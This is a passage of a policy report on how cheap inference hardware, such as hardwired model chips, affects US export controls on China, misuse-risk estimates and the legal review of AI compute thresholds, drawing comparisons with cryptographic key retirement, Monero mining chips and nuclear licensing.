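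### How the rules would score a hardwired chip

A hardwired model chip, such as the Taalas HC1, is harder to classify. The 2023 rule explicitly covers purpose-built chips, neural processors and processors that calculate inside their memory, but it does not mention chips whose parameters are fixed in the circuits.

The formula still allows an estimate of the HC1's scores. The chip produces 17,000 tokens a second from a model with 8 billion parameters, and each parameter takes one multiply-and-add step per token. That makes 136 trillion steps a second, or 272 trillion operations. The HC1's parameters have 3 or 6 bits, but the formula uses the bit length of the longer number in each multiplication. If the other number has 8 bits, the TPP is 2,176 and the density is about 2.7, which puts the chip outside both tiers. If it has 16 bits, the TPP is 4,352 and the density is about 5.3, which puts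 the chip in the lower tier. These figures are minimums, because the rule uses the theoretical peak and the HC1 may be able to do more when it serves several users.

The rule is also unclear about what counts as a multiplication. In the design by Liu and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, 16 multiplications replace 2,880. A seller who counted only the 16 physical multiplications would report a score 180 times lower than one who counted the 2,880 they replace. The department could argue that the rule is about the result, but the text leaves room for dispute.

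The 2026 bandwidth limit would not help, because the Bureau of Industry and Security defined bandwidth as the traffic between the processor and separate chips of dynamic memory, the ordinary kind that computers use. Parameters built into the processor, or held in fast memory on it as in Groq's original design, do not add to that traffic. A chip can therefore avoid the memory bottleneck and have a bandwidth of zero under the rule.

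TPP is less misleading for these chips than this suggests. An H20 running the same 8-billion-parameter model with 8-bit numbers could produce at most about 18,500 tokens a second for all its users, close to the HC1's 17,000, which is why their scores are similar. TPP doesn't reflect that the HC1 can give all those tokens to one user, while the H20 could give a single user only about 500. It also doesn't reflect price, and the HC1 may cost much less. If a chip with the same score costs a tenth as much, a buyer with a fixed budget gets ten times the output, and no threshold on individual chips accounts for that.

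There is a case for treating hardwired chips leniently, because they cannot train a model and officials would know exactly which model each one runs. If anyone can download that model, the buyer already has the capability and gains only cheaper or faster use of it. But a government worried about large numbers of AI agents working for a foreign military may care most about cheaper use. If such a chip needed a license, the January 2026 policy would probably not help its seller, because Taalas unveiled the HC1 a month after the cutoff for chips already on sale.

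### What China's factories could make

Export rules on finished chips matter less if China can make good substitutes. Somala reported that Huawei planned to produce 100,000 of its Ascend 910C processors and 300,000 of the older 910B in 2025. The share of 910Cs that worked had doubled in a year, to 40%. DeepSeek had got 60% of an H100's inference performance from a 910C by tuning its software.

Even if all 400,000 chips had performed that well, they would have equaled 240,000 H100s for inference, about a fifth of the capacity of the H20s Nvidia made in 2024, counting the H20s by bandwidth. Actual output may have been lower. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Kessler had a reason to emphasize the success of the controls, but Huawei had as much reason to be optimistic about its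 plans.

Huawei relies mainly on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which makes chips at roughly the 7-nanometer level without ASML's most advanced lithography machines, because the Dutch government does not allow ASML to sell them to China. Huawei also needs high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from two South Korean companies and one American one. SemiAnalysis argued in September 2025 that memory had become the main limit on Huawei's production. The December 2024 control was meant to create that limit, although stockpiles bought beforehand delayed its effect.

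That same month, Huawei announced two specialized versions of its next processor, the Ascend 950, for release during 2026. One is for processing prompts, which needs less bandwidth, so it uses cheaper memory that supplies 1.6 terabytes a second. The other is for training and generating text, and its memory supplies 4 terabytes a second, the same as the H20's. Huawei said it had developed both types of memory itself. Using different chips for the two stages of inference let it reserve its best memory for the work that needs more bandwidth.

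A more radical design could do without high-bandwidth memory. TSMC developed the HC1's manufacturing process from its 7-nanometer one, so SMIC might be able to make a similar chip. By Taalas's simulation, 30 such chips could run DeepSeek R1 at 12,000 tokens a second. If SMIC made 100,000 of them, as many as the 910Cs Huawei planned for 2025, they could run about 3,300 copies of the model and produce about 3.5 trillion tokens a day. That would add a lot to China's inference capacity, and the memory controls would not affect it.

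Several obstacles make this less likely than it looks from the arithmetic. Nobody has publicly shown a hardwired chip system running a model that large. SMIC would have to give up production of flexible processors, which can also train models and run newer ones. Chips built for DeepSeek R1, which dates from January 2025, would already be out of date. The Chinese Academy of Sciences design also assumes a 5-nanometer process, which is harder for SMIC than the process it uses for most of Huawei's chips.

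Systems built from chips made in even older factories would need many more of them. Groq made its first processor on a 14-nanometer process, a generation SMIC can also produce. Each processor has 230 megabytes of fast memory, so holding a 70-gigabyte model takes about 300 of them. A hardwired chip made on a 28-nanometer process might fit a seventh as many circuits as the HC1, so DeepSeek R1 might need 200 chips instead of 30, all constantly exchanging data. A government that cared more about supply than cost could build such a system. For a commercial service, the extra silicon, power and wiring would cancel much of the savings from specialization.

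Chinese designers would prefer to order from TSMC, and US rules make that difficult too. After TSMC-made circuits turned up in Huawei's AI processors in 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required manufacturers to presume that any advanced processor ordered by a designer the department had not approved was a restricted data-center chip. The November 2026 rule leaves designers based in China, or with a parent company there, fewer ways to overcome this presumption. For hardwired chips, the presumption may matter more than TPP, because the manufacturer has to assume that the chip is restricted before anyone has settled how to score it.

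### Whether the controls still work

Somala argued that efficiency was weakening the controls. He calculated that DeepSeek's R1 cost about 1/27 as much to run as OpenAI's comparable o1. If controls left China with a fifteenth as much hardware as the United States, but its models were 30 times as efficient, he argued that it could run twice as much inference. Older GPUs also stay useful for inference much longer than for training, and he estimated that a chip one generation old might deliver 60 to 70% of the latest chip's inference performance. China also had many scattered GPUs, left over from a rush to build models in 2023, that were too poorly connected for large training runs but good enough for inference.

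The factor of 30 is the weak part of this argument, because it holds only while American companies fail to adopt the same methods, and DeepSeek published many of its own. Once both sides use them, the country with 15 times the hardware can again run 15 times as much inference. The comparison of R1 with o1 may also reflect OpenAI's profit margin, not just DeepSeek's efficiency. His points about older chips and scattered GPUs are stronger because they depend on how inference works rather than on one company's lead.

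Those who think the controls still work can point to what Chinese companies do. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Chinese developers also rent American chips abroad, which they would have less reason to do if they could get enough at home. By Epoch AI's estimate, the TPUs that Broadcom shipped in one quarter of 2026 had the computing power of two million H100s, while the chips Huawei planned to make in all of 2025 were equivalent to a few hundred thousand. Huawei has probably expanded since, but it would have had to grow many times over to catch up.

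The two views partly concern different goals. The shortage of chips still matters for keeping China from training the largest models or running as many copies of them as American companies can. But efficiency matters more for keeping China from using AI of a given level for military purposes, because each improvement lets the same chips do more, whatever American companies achieve. Roodman estimates that the cost of a fixed level of performance falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, a country with a fifteenth of its rival's hardware could, after about a year, run as much AI of that level as its rival could at the start.

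Controls can also strengthen the industry they are meant to hold back. Another commenter told the department in 2023 that its first rule had significantly boosted Chinese suppliers of materials. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it knew Chinese companies might try to fill the gaps, and that it had aimed the controls at things China needed but could not make. In 2024, high-bandwidth memory was one of those things. If Huawei can make its own in large quantities, the United States will lose one of its most effective limits on Chinese inference, even if no Chinese processor matches Nvidia's on TPP.

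## Risk estimates that assume running AI is expensive

Someone who downloads a model's parameters avoids the cost of training it but still has to pay to run it. Several estimates of how much harm AI could do depend on the cost of running models. That cost is central to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), a report by Ord, a University of Oxford researcher, on models that do better when they compute for longer before answering. Ord cites research in which using ten times as much computation to run a model improves performance about as much as using three to ten times as much to train it. The gains often level off after a few more tenfold increases.

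### Ord's argument

Ord considers what would happen if developers relied mainly on this method instead of training ever larger models. His argument has four premises:

1. AI improves mainly because models do more computation for each task.
2. A model that performs better therefore needs more computation every time someone uses it.
3. That computation stays expensive.
4. Whoever runs the model has to pay for it, including someone who stole or downloaded the parameters.

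Few people could then afford to use the best AI on a large scale, at least at first. Ord starts from Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate that the chips needed to train a leading model could afterwards run millions of copies of it. If each copy needed 100 times as much computation, the same chips could run only 1% as many. The first systems to match human workers might even cost more than the workers, which would give governments and safety researchers time to study them before they changed the economy.

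Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, would also have somewhat smaller benefits and risks. The theft of a company's parameters would matter somewhat less too, because the thief would still have to pay most of the cost of using them.

Ord makes an exception for people who need only a few answers. Someone seeking dangerous information about chemical or biological weapons could spend heavily on a handful of tasks, and more models would be good enough at that level of spending. His argument is therefore reassuring about large-scale use but not about rare, very harmful uses.

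### The premise that a cheap chip removes

The third premise does not hold if inference chips are cheap. Ord's argument is about the number of operations a model needs, but hardware can lower the price of each operation.

Suppose a person's work costs $40 an hour, and a model that gained all its ability from training could do an hour's worth of that work for $1. A model that needed 100 times as much computation to do the same work would cost $100, so few employers would use it. On a chip that cut the cost of each operation to a tenth, it would cost $10, and employers would have a strong reason to use it instead of the person.

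The third premise has already proved weak, mostly for reasons other than better chips. OpenAI's o3 is one of Ord's main examples of heavy computation at the time of use, and matching its science score soon became about 725 times cheaper. If costs fall 13-fold a year, Roodman's average rate, a model that is 100 times too expensive becomes affordable in about 22 months.

Better training can undermine the second premise. Developers can let a model compute for a long time, then train a new model to give the same answers quickly. Google DeepMind did this with its Go program AlphaGo Zero. The trained program had an Elo rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves and 3,055 when it chose moves without searching. The best human players had ratings in the low 3,000s. Training therefore let the program play at a professional level with little computation per move, although it still needed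 the search to play at its best. Ord was unsure whether the method would work as well for language models.

Cheap flexible accelerators weaken both of Ord's conclusions, but cheap hardwired chips weaken his conclusion about open-weight models more than his conclusion about theft. A hardwired model chip would be most useful to people who wanted to run a popular open-weight model, because a manufacturer could sell many copies of the same chip. A thief with a company's newest parameters would have to find someone to make a chip with those parameters built in.

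### How many copies the world can run

Ord's point about the number of copies depends on how much computing capacity exists, which a lower price does not immediately change. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* gives Epoch AI's estimate of the growth in capacity for running agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. If growth continued at that pace, it would take about three years to make up for a hundredfold drop in the number of copies.

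Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents could run at once on the AI hardware that manufacturers will have produced from 2025 through 2027. They started from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, which limits production, calculated how many of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs that memory could supply, and multiplied by the number of agents each GPU could run. They arrived at tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models of autumn 2026. Working day and night, these agents would put in as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

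The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents with a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. These are estimates of capacity, and Li and Bye warn that there may not be enough demand for that many agents. But the method leaves out chips that need no high-bandwidth memory, such as the Taalas HC1, so producing hardwired chips at scale would add to the total.

Even the lower figure makes it unlikely that only a few copies of the best models could run. However, it covers all the world's hardware, while Amodei was describing one developer's chips. The first copies of a new model might still be scarce for months.

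High demand could also keep prices up. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them from a given model was growing 3.4-fold. Both figures are uncertain, especially the one for demand, which relies on indirect evidence such as the number of tokens Google processes. If they are right, access to the best models will become more expensive. Epoch AI expected everyday users to move to smaller, cheaper models, which would soon match the best models available in May.

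While it lasted, a shortage like this would support Ord's conclusion about large-scale use, but it would do little to stop someone who needed only a few million tokens or already owned the hardware.

### Estimates that give the attacker a budget

Another way to judge a threat is to ask what an attacker with a given budget could do. RAND, an American research institute, did this in its 2024 work on protecting AI models' parameters from theft, sorting attackers into five classes by money, people and time. The lowest class is roughly one skilled person with up to $1,000 and a few days. The middle class has about ten people, several months and up to $1 million, and the highest has about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. A developer can then decide which classes its security should withstand.

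These classes link an attacker's ability to the number of skilled people it employs. If AI agents can do some of those people's work, a small group with enough computing power might perform like a larger one. Cheap inference would then make a class's budget a less reliable guide to its ability, even if no attacker had more money to spend.

Researchers have published few figures for what such work costs with AI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled security test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, succeeded against all six targets without human help, at a cost of about $1,000 per target. The lowest class in RAND's scheme could afford that sum, although it excludes the time the researchers spent preparing the test.

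If attacking one target costs $1,000, attacking a thousand would cost $1 million. If computation is the whole cost, a tenfold fall in its price would cut that to $100,000, but would save an attacker with a single target only $900. The cost of running the model therefore limits how many targets an attacker can afford more than it prevents the first attempt.

Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) instead judges an AI model by how much it lowers the cost of each stage of a cyberattack. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues compare their method to measuring inflation. A statistics office tracks the price of a fixed basket of goods, and they propose tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks. They chose seven types of attack for the basket, based on more than 12,000 instances in which people had tried to use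 AI in attacks.

For each type, evaluators use records of past incidents and experts' estimates to identify bottlenecks, the stages that have traditionally required the most time, effort or expertise. They then test how much a model reduces what those stages require, and combine the results into a "cost differential score". A model that speeds up an easy stage changes the total very little, while a model that removes a bottleneck could allow many more people to carry out the whole operation.

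Rodriguez and colleagues suggest measuring how long the model takes compared with a person, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user needs, and how easily it can repeat the task. None of these is the price of running the model. In their framework the expensive part of an attack is human skill, whereas in Ord's argument it is computation, and both can be right about different operations.

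### What share of the cost is computation?

A simple formula shows how much an operation saves when computation becomes cheaper:

saving = s × (1 − 1/k)

Here s is computation's share of the total cost, and k is the factor by which computation gets cheaper. If computation is 20% of the total, making it ten times cheaper cuts the total by 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%. If it is 90%, the same change cuts the total by 81%. The table applies the formula to two invented operations that each cost $1 million at the start.

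| Computation's share at the start | Cost after a tenfold fall | Cost after a second tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $820,000 | $802,000 |
| 90% | $190,000 | $109,000 |

Even if computation were free, the first operation would cost at least $800,000 and the second at least $100,000. In both cases, the second tenfold fall in the price of computation saves much less than the first, because computation is by then a smaller share of the total cost.

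The formula assumes that people run the operation the same way after the price of computation falls, but they may replace some labor with computation. Suppose the organizer of the first operation spends $200,000 on computation and $800,000 on staff. AI could do half the staff's work, but the extra computation would cost $600,000, more than the $400,000 it would save in wages. After a tenfold fall in price, the organizer spends $20,000 on the original computation, $60,000 on the extra computation and $400,000 on staff, for a total of $480,000. That is a saving of 52%, compared with 18% if the organizer had kept all the staff.

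An estimate based on today's budgets can therefore be too low, even if it gets computation's current share right. It also has to consider which jobs AI could do if it were cheaper. A framework like Google DeepMind's helps with this by showing which of the expensive human stages a model can take over.

### Campaigns that already fit on a desktop computer

For some kinds of misuse, computation is already such a small expense that better chips would hardly matter. In *Small models, big threats*, RAND researcher Puri (2026) estimated the hardware needed to run four harmful campaigns with models of fewer than 30 billion parameters: email fraud against a company, voice-cloning scams, political disinformation, and the mass production of fake sexual images for extortion.

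Puri based the size of each simulated campaign on real events. The disinformation campaign, for example, is modeled on a network of automated accounts that posted about 65,000 messages around the Brexit referendum. He measured the operations and memory traffic needed to produce each piece of text, audio or imagery on an Nvidia V100, an older data-center GPU. From the totals, he calculated how fast a chip would have to be to finish in the time available.

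Because many of the details were uncertain, he repeated the calculation with values drawn at random from plausible ranges, such as 50,000 to 100,000 posts. He then multiplied the upper estimates by ten to allow for work he had left out, and divided the lower ones by ten to allow for more efficient software.

For every campaign, a single V100 or an Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop computer chip, could have handled much of the estimated range. Ten V100s would have been enough for even the highest estimates, and Puri noted that a buyer could get them secondhand for a few thousand dollars. US export rules did not restrict either chip.

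His figures also allow a rough estimate of the computing cost. The largest disinformation campaign he simulated had 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each, or 10 million tokens. In the earlier comparison with the HC1, a busy H100 produced a million tokens from an 8-billion-parameter model for about five cents. If a 30-billion-parameter model cost four times as much, generating all the posts would cost about $2, or $20 with Puri's tenfold allowance. A chip that ran the model at a tenth of the cost would save the organizer at most $18.

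Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved such small models are good enough, but he cites an experiment in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. He also examined more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to reach one middling test score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Models tuned to do well on the tests may account for part of that drop.

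The simulations also leave out much of the work a campaign requires. In the email case, Puri assumes that the attackers already have the access they need, and he does not estimate the cost of collecting the money or avoiding the police. His paper therefore shows that the cost of computation would not stop these campaigns, but it does not show that the campaigns as a whole are cheap.

Puri argues that governments could not solve the problem by lowering their limits on computing power, because ordinary users need as much of it as the campaigns do. He even says that each of the five legitimate uses he examined takes more computation than any of the campaigns. His own figures contradict this for the smaller uses. Screening a 1,000-person company's email for eight hours takes at most 10¹⁵ operations, while the largest disinformation campaign takes about 6 × 10¹⁷, assuming the usual two operations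 per parameter per token. But predicting the structures of 559 proteins for a scientific study takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸, so a limit strict enough to stop the campaign could also stop the study.

### When more computation means more harm

Cheaper chips matter most when harm grows with the amount of computation and other costs are small. Puri accepts that limits on computing power can help with such threats, including mass surveillance and swarms of autonomous drones.

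Surveillance is a clear example because a government may already have the data. Suppose it wants a model to read 10,000 tokens (several thousand words) a day from each of 100 million people, or a trillion tokens a day in total. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, this would cost $365 million a year. Chips that cut the price per token to a tenth would lower the bill to $36.5 million. Many more governments could afford that, and a government that already paid the higher amount could use a better model or read ten times as much.

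Ord's argument is most useful in cases like this, because whoever reads the messages has to pay for each one and a single good answer is not enough. His reassurance also depends most on the price of chips in these cases. Such a government could use a hardwired chip, since it may be satisfied with the same model for years and would have enough work to recover the design cost.

A government without the data needed for surveillance would first have to build a system to collect it, so computation would be a smaller share of the total cost. The same chip could therefore make surveillance much cheaper for a government that already has the data but barely change the cost for one that doesn't.

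### Defenders and the costs that remain

Defenders can use cheap computation too. If a security test costs $1,000, a software company can run it on its own product before release, and one repair can protect every user. An attacker who pays the same $1,000 may find the weakness already fixed. If the price fell tenfold, the company could test ten times as often or check products it now ignores.

This works only if the company acts first and its users install the repair. Bogaart and colleagues expect attacks to increase as more capable open-weight models come out, because repairs take time to reach users. Many organizations also lack the staff to act on what a test finds, and cheaper chips don't change that. Defenders may be even worse off in biology. Puri points out that designing a deadly pathogen with AI could be much easier than making a vaccine and distributing it to a whole population.

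Physical requirements still protect against some of these dangers. A person with a design for a pathogen also needs a laboratory and materials, which Puri suggests governments should guard more carefully. In the formula, computation is a small share of such a project's cost, so cheaper inference saves little. But the money saved may be the wrong measure if the model supplies knowledge that its user could not have bought at any price.

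Some evidence suggests that these remaining costs have held back ordinary cybercrime. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026, reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident, even though AI models had become much better at cybercrime tasks by then. But the polls covered only a short period and could easily have missed attacks on companies or a few very serious incidents.

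The two polls may also have come too early to show the effect of cheap, downloadable models. Epoch AI estimated in October that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. With that lag, an open-weight model that matched the leading models of June 2026 would appear around the turn of the year, after both polls.

The risk of being caught depends only partly on the price of computation. A company that sells access to its model can watch for misuse and close accounts, as OpenAI has done with accounts involved in cyberattacks. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home avoids this monitoring, and cheaper hardware lets more people do so with larger models. The police can still investigate contacts with victims and money transfers, which leave the same traces wherever the model runs.

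## How regulators could notice a sudden fall in cost

Users of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) had public estimates of the price of a code-breaking machine for two decades before 1998, but no schedule for acting on them. Cryptographers now retire keys on scheduled dates. Users of the digital currency Monero learned to detect secret specialized chips from public records, and American physicists once tried to add a similar check to nuclear licensing. Some AI laws require regulators to revisit their thresholds, but no official has yet changed a threshold under these laws.

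### Retirement dates and challenge problems

Anyone who chooses a key length has to guess how cheap an attack will be many years later. Lenstra, in *Key Lengths*, a handbook chapter from about 2004, reduced this guess to a rule. He measured an attack in dollar-days, the price of the equipment multiplied by the days it needs. By one estimate from 1980, a $50 million machine would find a DES key in two days, which is 100 million dollar-days. Lenstra assumed that this cost halves every 18 months, and he treated the protection DES offered in 1982, about 40 million dollar-days, as adequate for business. Each extra key bit doubles the work, so it buys another 18 months:

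last adequate year = 1982 + 1.5 × (key length in bits − 56)

By this rule, an 80-bit key was good until 2018.

At the same rate of halving, breaking a DES key would cost about 250,000 dollar-days in 1993 and 24,000 in 1998. Wiener's 1993 design needed about 150,000. EFF's machine needed up to 1.1 million, but that includes the design cost, which Lenstra left out. His rule works for purpose-built machines because it starts from the price of one, even though nobody had publicly built it in 1980. The rule is less reliable when algorithms improve because, as Lenstra pointed out, the chip industry works to keep up a steady pace of improvement, while nothing similar controls the pace of discoveries in code-breaking.

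According to a NIST table reproduced in AQtive Guard's *Cryptographic keylengths* (2025), US federal agencies may protect new data at a security strength of 112 bits, which includes 2048-bit RSA keys, until the end of 2030. From 2031 they need at least 128 bits. Breaking a 2048-bit key on GPUs would cost quadrillions of dollars, so this date would not be too late even if a new chip cut that cost a thousandfold.

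NIST has since proposed relaxing part of the schedule. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, by Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024), is its draft plan for moving to encryption that quantum computers could not break. According to a copy from NAESB, an energy-industry standards board, NIST would only discourage 112-bit signatures after 2030 and would forbid them, along with longer RSA keys, after 2035. Organizations could then replace their systems once instead of twice. *NIST IR 8547* (2024), an updated commentary on the draft, reports that an executive order in June 2026 effectively made 2030 a deadline for the most important federal systems.

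Public challenge problems test such forecasts against what people can do, but only if somebody attempts them. The RSA factoring record stayed the same for six and a half years before rising twice in September 2026, even though data centers had been installing large numbers of suitable GPUs for much of that time. A long period without a new record may mean that a problem is still expensive to solve, or only that nobody has recently moved the software to cheaper machines.

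### Estimates for a machine nobody has built

A large enough quantum computer could break RSA with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. No such machine exists, but researchers regularly recalculate how many physical qubits, the basic and error-prone components of a quantum computer, it would need. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* reports that the estimate for a 2048-bit key fell from a billion qubits in 2012 to 20 million in 2019. Craig Gidney, a Google researcher, lowered it to under a million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025). In February 2026 a Sydney start-up published a design called Pinnacle that would need fewer than 100,000.

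These headlines exaggerate the change because a smaller machine can take longer. Multiplying qubits by running time gives a measure similar to Lenstra's dollar-days.

| Estimate for a 2048-bit RSA key | Physical qubits | Running time | Million qubit-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 160 |
| Gidney, 2025 | under 1 million | under a week | under 168 |
| Pinnacle, February 2026 | under 100,000 | nearly a month | about 70 |
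| Oratomic, 2026, atom-based | 10,000 | 100 years | about 8,800 |
| Cat qubits, October 2026 | 23,000 | 3.14 days | 1.7 |
| Cat qubits, November 2026 | 51,703 | 13.5 hours | 0.7 |

Between 2019 and February 2026, the estimated number of qubits fell about 200-fold, but estimated qubit-hours fell by little more than half. The Dutch research institute QuTech (2026) made the same point about the company Oratomic's estimate, which has the fewest qubits in the table and by far the longest running time.

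The last two rows show a much larger fall, but for a different kind of hardware, cat qubits, which are designed to suppress one of the two main types of error. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, 2026) assumed that they would suppress it completely, and gave a figure of 45,000 qubits for a less favorable case. The November figure comes from *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026), which cut the running time for a more conventional million-qubit machine only from 3.10 days to 2.66.

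A smaller machine may also be harder to build. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that Pinnacle would need to connect each qubit to ten others, and that its error-correction method still lacks extensive simulations and efficient decoders. It says a flat chip with half a million qubits, each connected to four others, is better understood and is probably a more feasible way to break another common type of encryption.

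This way of watching costs has a great advantage over the challenge problems because it gives a warning before anyone has built the machine. The cryptographer Samuel Jaques maintains a chart that compares existing quantum computers with what code-breaking would require, so readers can see how far the requirement has fallen and how far the hardware has advanced. He also cites an argument by Michele Mosca, another quantum computing researcher, that even if the machine is ten years away, it is already too late to start replacing the encryption if the time replacement takes plus the time today's messages must stay secret exceeds ten years. For AI rules the comparison is simpler, because the warning only has to come early enough for officials to finish responding before the cheap hardware is in wide use.

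### Secret chips in Monero

Monero's developers wanted people to mine it on ordinary computers. Between March 2017 and February 2018, the network's speed rose from 60 million hashes a second to more than 750 million, and 77% of that computing power came from unknown miners. An analysis published by HackerNoon in March 2018 considered three explanations: the rise in Monero's price from about $12 to $500 had attracted miners, criminals were mining on hijacked computers, or somebody was secretly using purpose-built chips.

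Before Monero slightly changed its mining function in early April, the analysis proposed using the planned change to test whether purpose-built chips were mining on the network. Owners of ordinary computers could update their software, so any drop in their speed would mostly disappear within days. Purpose-built chips could not adapt, and replacing them would take months. When the change came, more than half of the network's computing power disappeared at once and did not quickly return.

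Bitmain advertised a speed of 220,000 hashes a second for its new machine. At that speed, about 1,700 machines could have supplied half of the February total. Manufacturers began advertising such machines only in March, a month after Monero's developers had announced their plan, so anyone relying on product announcements would have learned of the chips shortly before they became useless.

Outsiders have also found signs of new mining hardware in the blocks themselves. Miners vary a number called a nonce with each attempt, and the nonces of winning blocks should be spread evenly. Coin Metrics' *State of the Network* explains that the spread is uneven on many networks, often because new mining hardware generates nonces differently. BitMEX's *The Mystery Of The Bitcoin Nonce Pattern* relays an observation from January 2019 that a strange pattern in Monero's nonces had disappeared after a change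 to the mining function, which suggested that purpose-built chips had caused it. Coin Metrics' *The Signal & The Nonce* later compared nonces in Bitcoin's blocks with those from real machines to estimate the market share of each major model.

The chips apparently returned to Monero. After another software change in March 2019, one tracking site showed an 83% fall in the network's hash rate, from 1.3 billion hashes a second to 210 million, though CryptoGlobe (2019) cautioned that the full effect was still unclear. Monitoring for such falls may have missed the next machine altogether. Bitmain began selling the Antminer X5 in 2023, but CriptoNoticias reports speculation by a Monero contributor that it had been mining since about 2021. Monero's former lead developer said the machine contained many general-purpose processors, not purpose-built chips. If so, a software change would not have shut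 it out, and no sudden fall in the hash rate would have revealed its use.

Monero was unusually easy to observe because its public record shows how much mining the whole network does, and its developers could change the mining function and see how much mining stopped. AI companies publish no such record of the tokens they produce, and a regulator cannot switch off one kind of chip to see how much output disappears.

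### A petition about uranium enrichment

In July 2010, Physics World's *US physicists call for change in nuclear licensing* reported the American Physical Society's fear that smaller, more efficient ways of enriching uranium would make nuclear weapons more likely to spread. That November, the society petitioned the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear facilities, to require an assessment of proliferation risks from every applicant for an enrichment or reprocessing license.

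The society argued that the existing process scattered the relevant questions across an application without bringing them together. It also pointed out that one applicant, GE-Hitachi Global Laser Enrichment, had already done an assessment voluntarily, without delaying its project or adding much to the cost. Nearly 2,400 people wrote in support, according to APS (2013).

The NRC issued that company's license in September 2012 while still considering the petition, which it rejected in May 2013. The NRC's *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013) gives the reasons. A company has no access to intelligence about which countries or groups might want the technology, so its assessment would have little value. The State Department and other agencies have that information, and they had already assessed this technology before it came to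 the United States from Australia. The NRC also considered a domestic licensing case the wrong place to set national policy on proliferation.

The commissioners granted a small part of what the physicists wanted. They instructed staff to check periodically whether the rules are strong enough for enrichment technologies the NRC has not licensed before, according to a memorandum in *Staff Requirements* (Bavol, 2013).

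The NRC's objection about information also has some force for AI. A chip designer knows its own costs better than any official, but it cannot judge what a foreign military or a criminal group would do with the chip. The NRC also took two and a half years to decide the petition, longer than Google needed to design, build and install its first AI chip.

### Legal duties to revisit AI thresholds

Under paragraph 3 of the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations when developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" make this necessary. A delegated act lets the Commission change details of a law without a new legislative process, although the European Parliament or the member states can object. Article 97 of the *EU AI Act* grants this power for five years from August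 2024 and extends it automatically unless Parliament or the member states oppose the extension.

The Commission has not used its power to change the threshold, which was still 10²⁵ in September 2026. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans in September 2025. According to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), an internal note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but postponed work on the other criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the Commission had still not committed to an update, though experts and governments had urged one.

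The threshold is hard to update partly because people disagree about whether to raise or lower it. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies, while progress in algorithms is a reason to lower it. Under Article 51(3), thresholds should reflect the state of the art, but the article does not specify how more efficient hardware should affect a threshold measured in operations. One possible reading is that the threshold should rise as cheaper hardware makes the largest training runs larger, even though that would exempt older models.

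California's SB 53 sets a fixed timetable for review but gives officials less power. By January 1, 2027, and annually after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* lists what the department must consider, including federal and international thresholds, whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check this. The list does not mention hardware prices, but the department must consider technological developments in general.

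The first report is not yet due, and California's register of reports that agencies must submit to the legislature showed no filing as of August 2026 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). Only the legislature can act on the recommendations. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general change the definitions directly, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Legislators removed that power, which keeps an important decision with elected representatives but makes it slower.

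### Signals from the chip market

Regulators could look in six places for signs that AI hardware is about to become much cheaper. The warning times below are rough estimates, based mainly on how long chips take to design and manufacture.

| Signal | Who has the data | Warning before wide use | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip announcements and funding | companies, investors, the press | months to a few years | secret projects and chips for a company's own use |
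| Factory and memory orders | chip manufacturers and three main memory makers | six months or more | chips from older factories, if officials watch only the newest |
| Independent tests of cost per token | testing firms | little or none | hardware that testers cannot use |
| Market prices | rental companies and price indexes | none | savings that the owner keeps as profit |
| Epoch AI's chip data | the public | none for a new chip, years for a growing stock | undisclosed chips and their production costs |
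| Export license filings | the US Commerce Department | weeks to months before shipment | domestic sales and chips that need no license |

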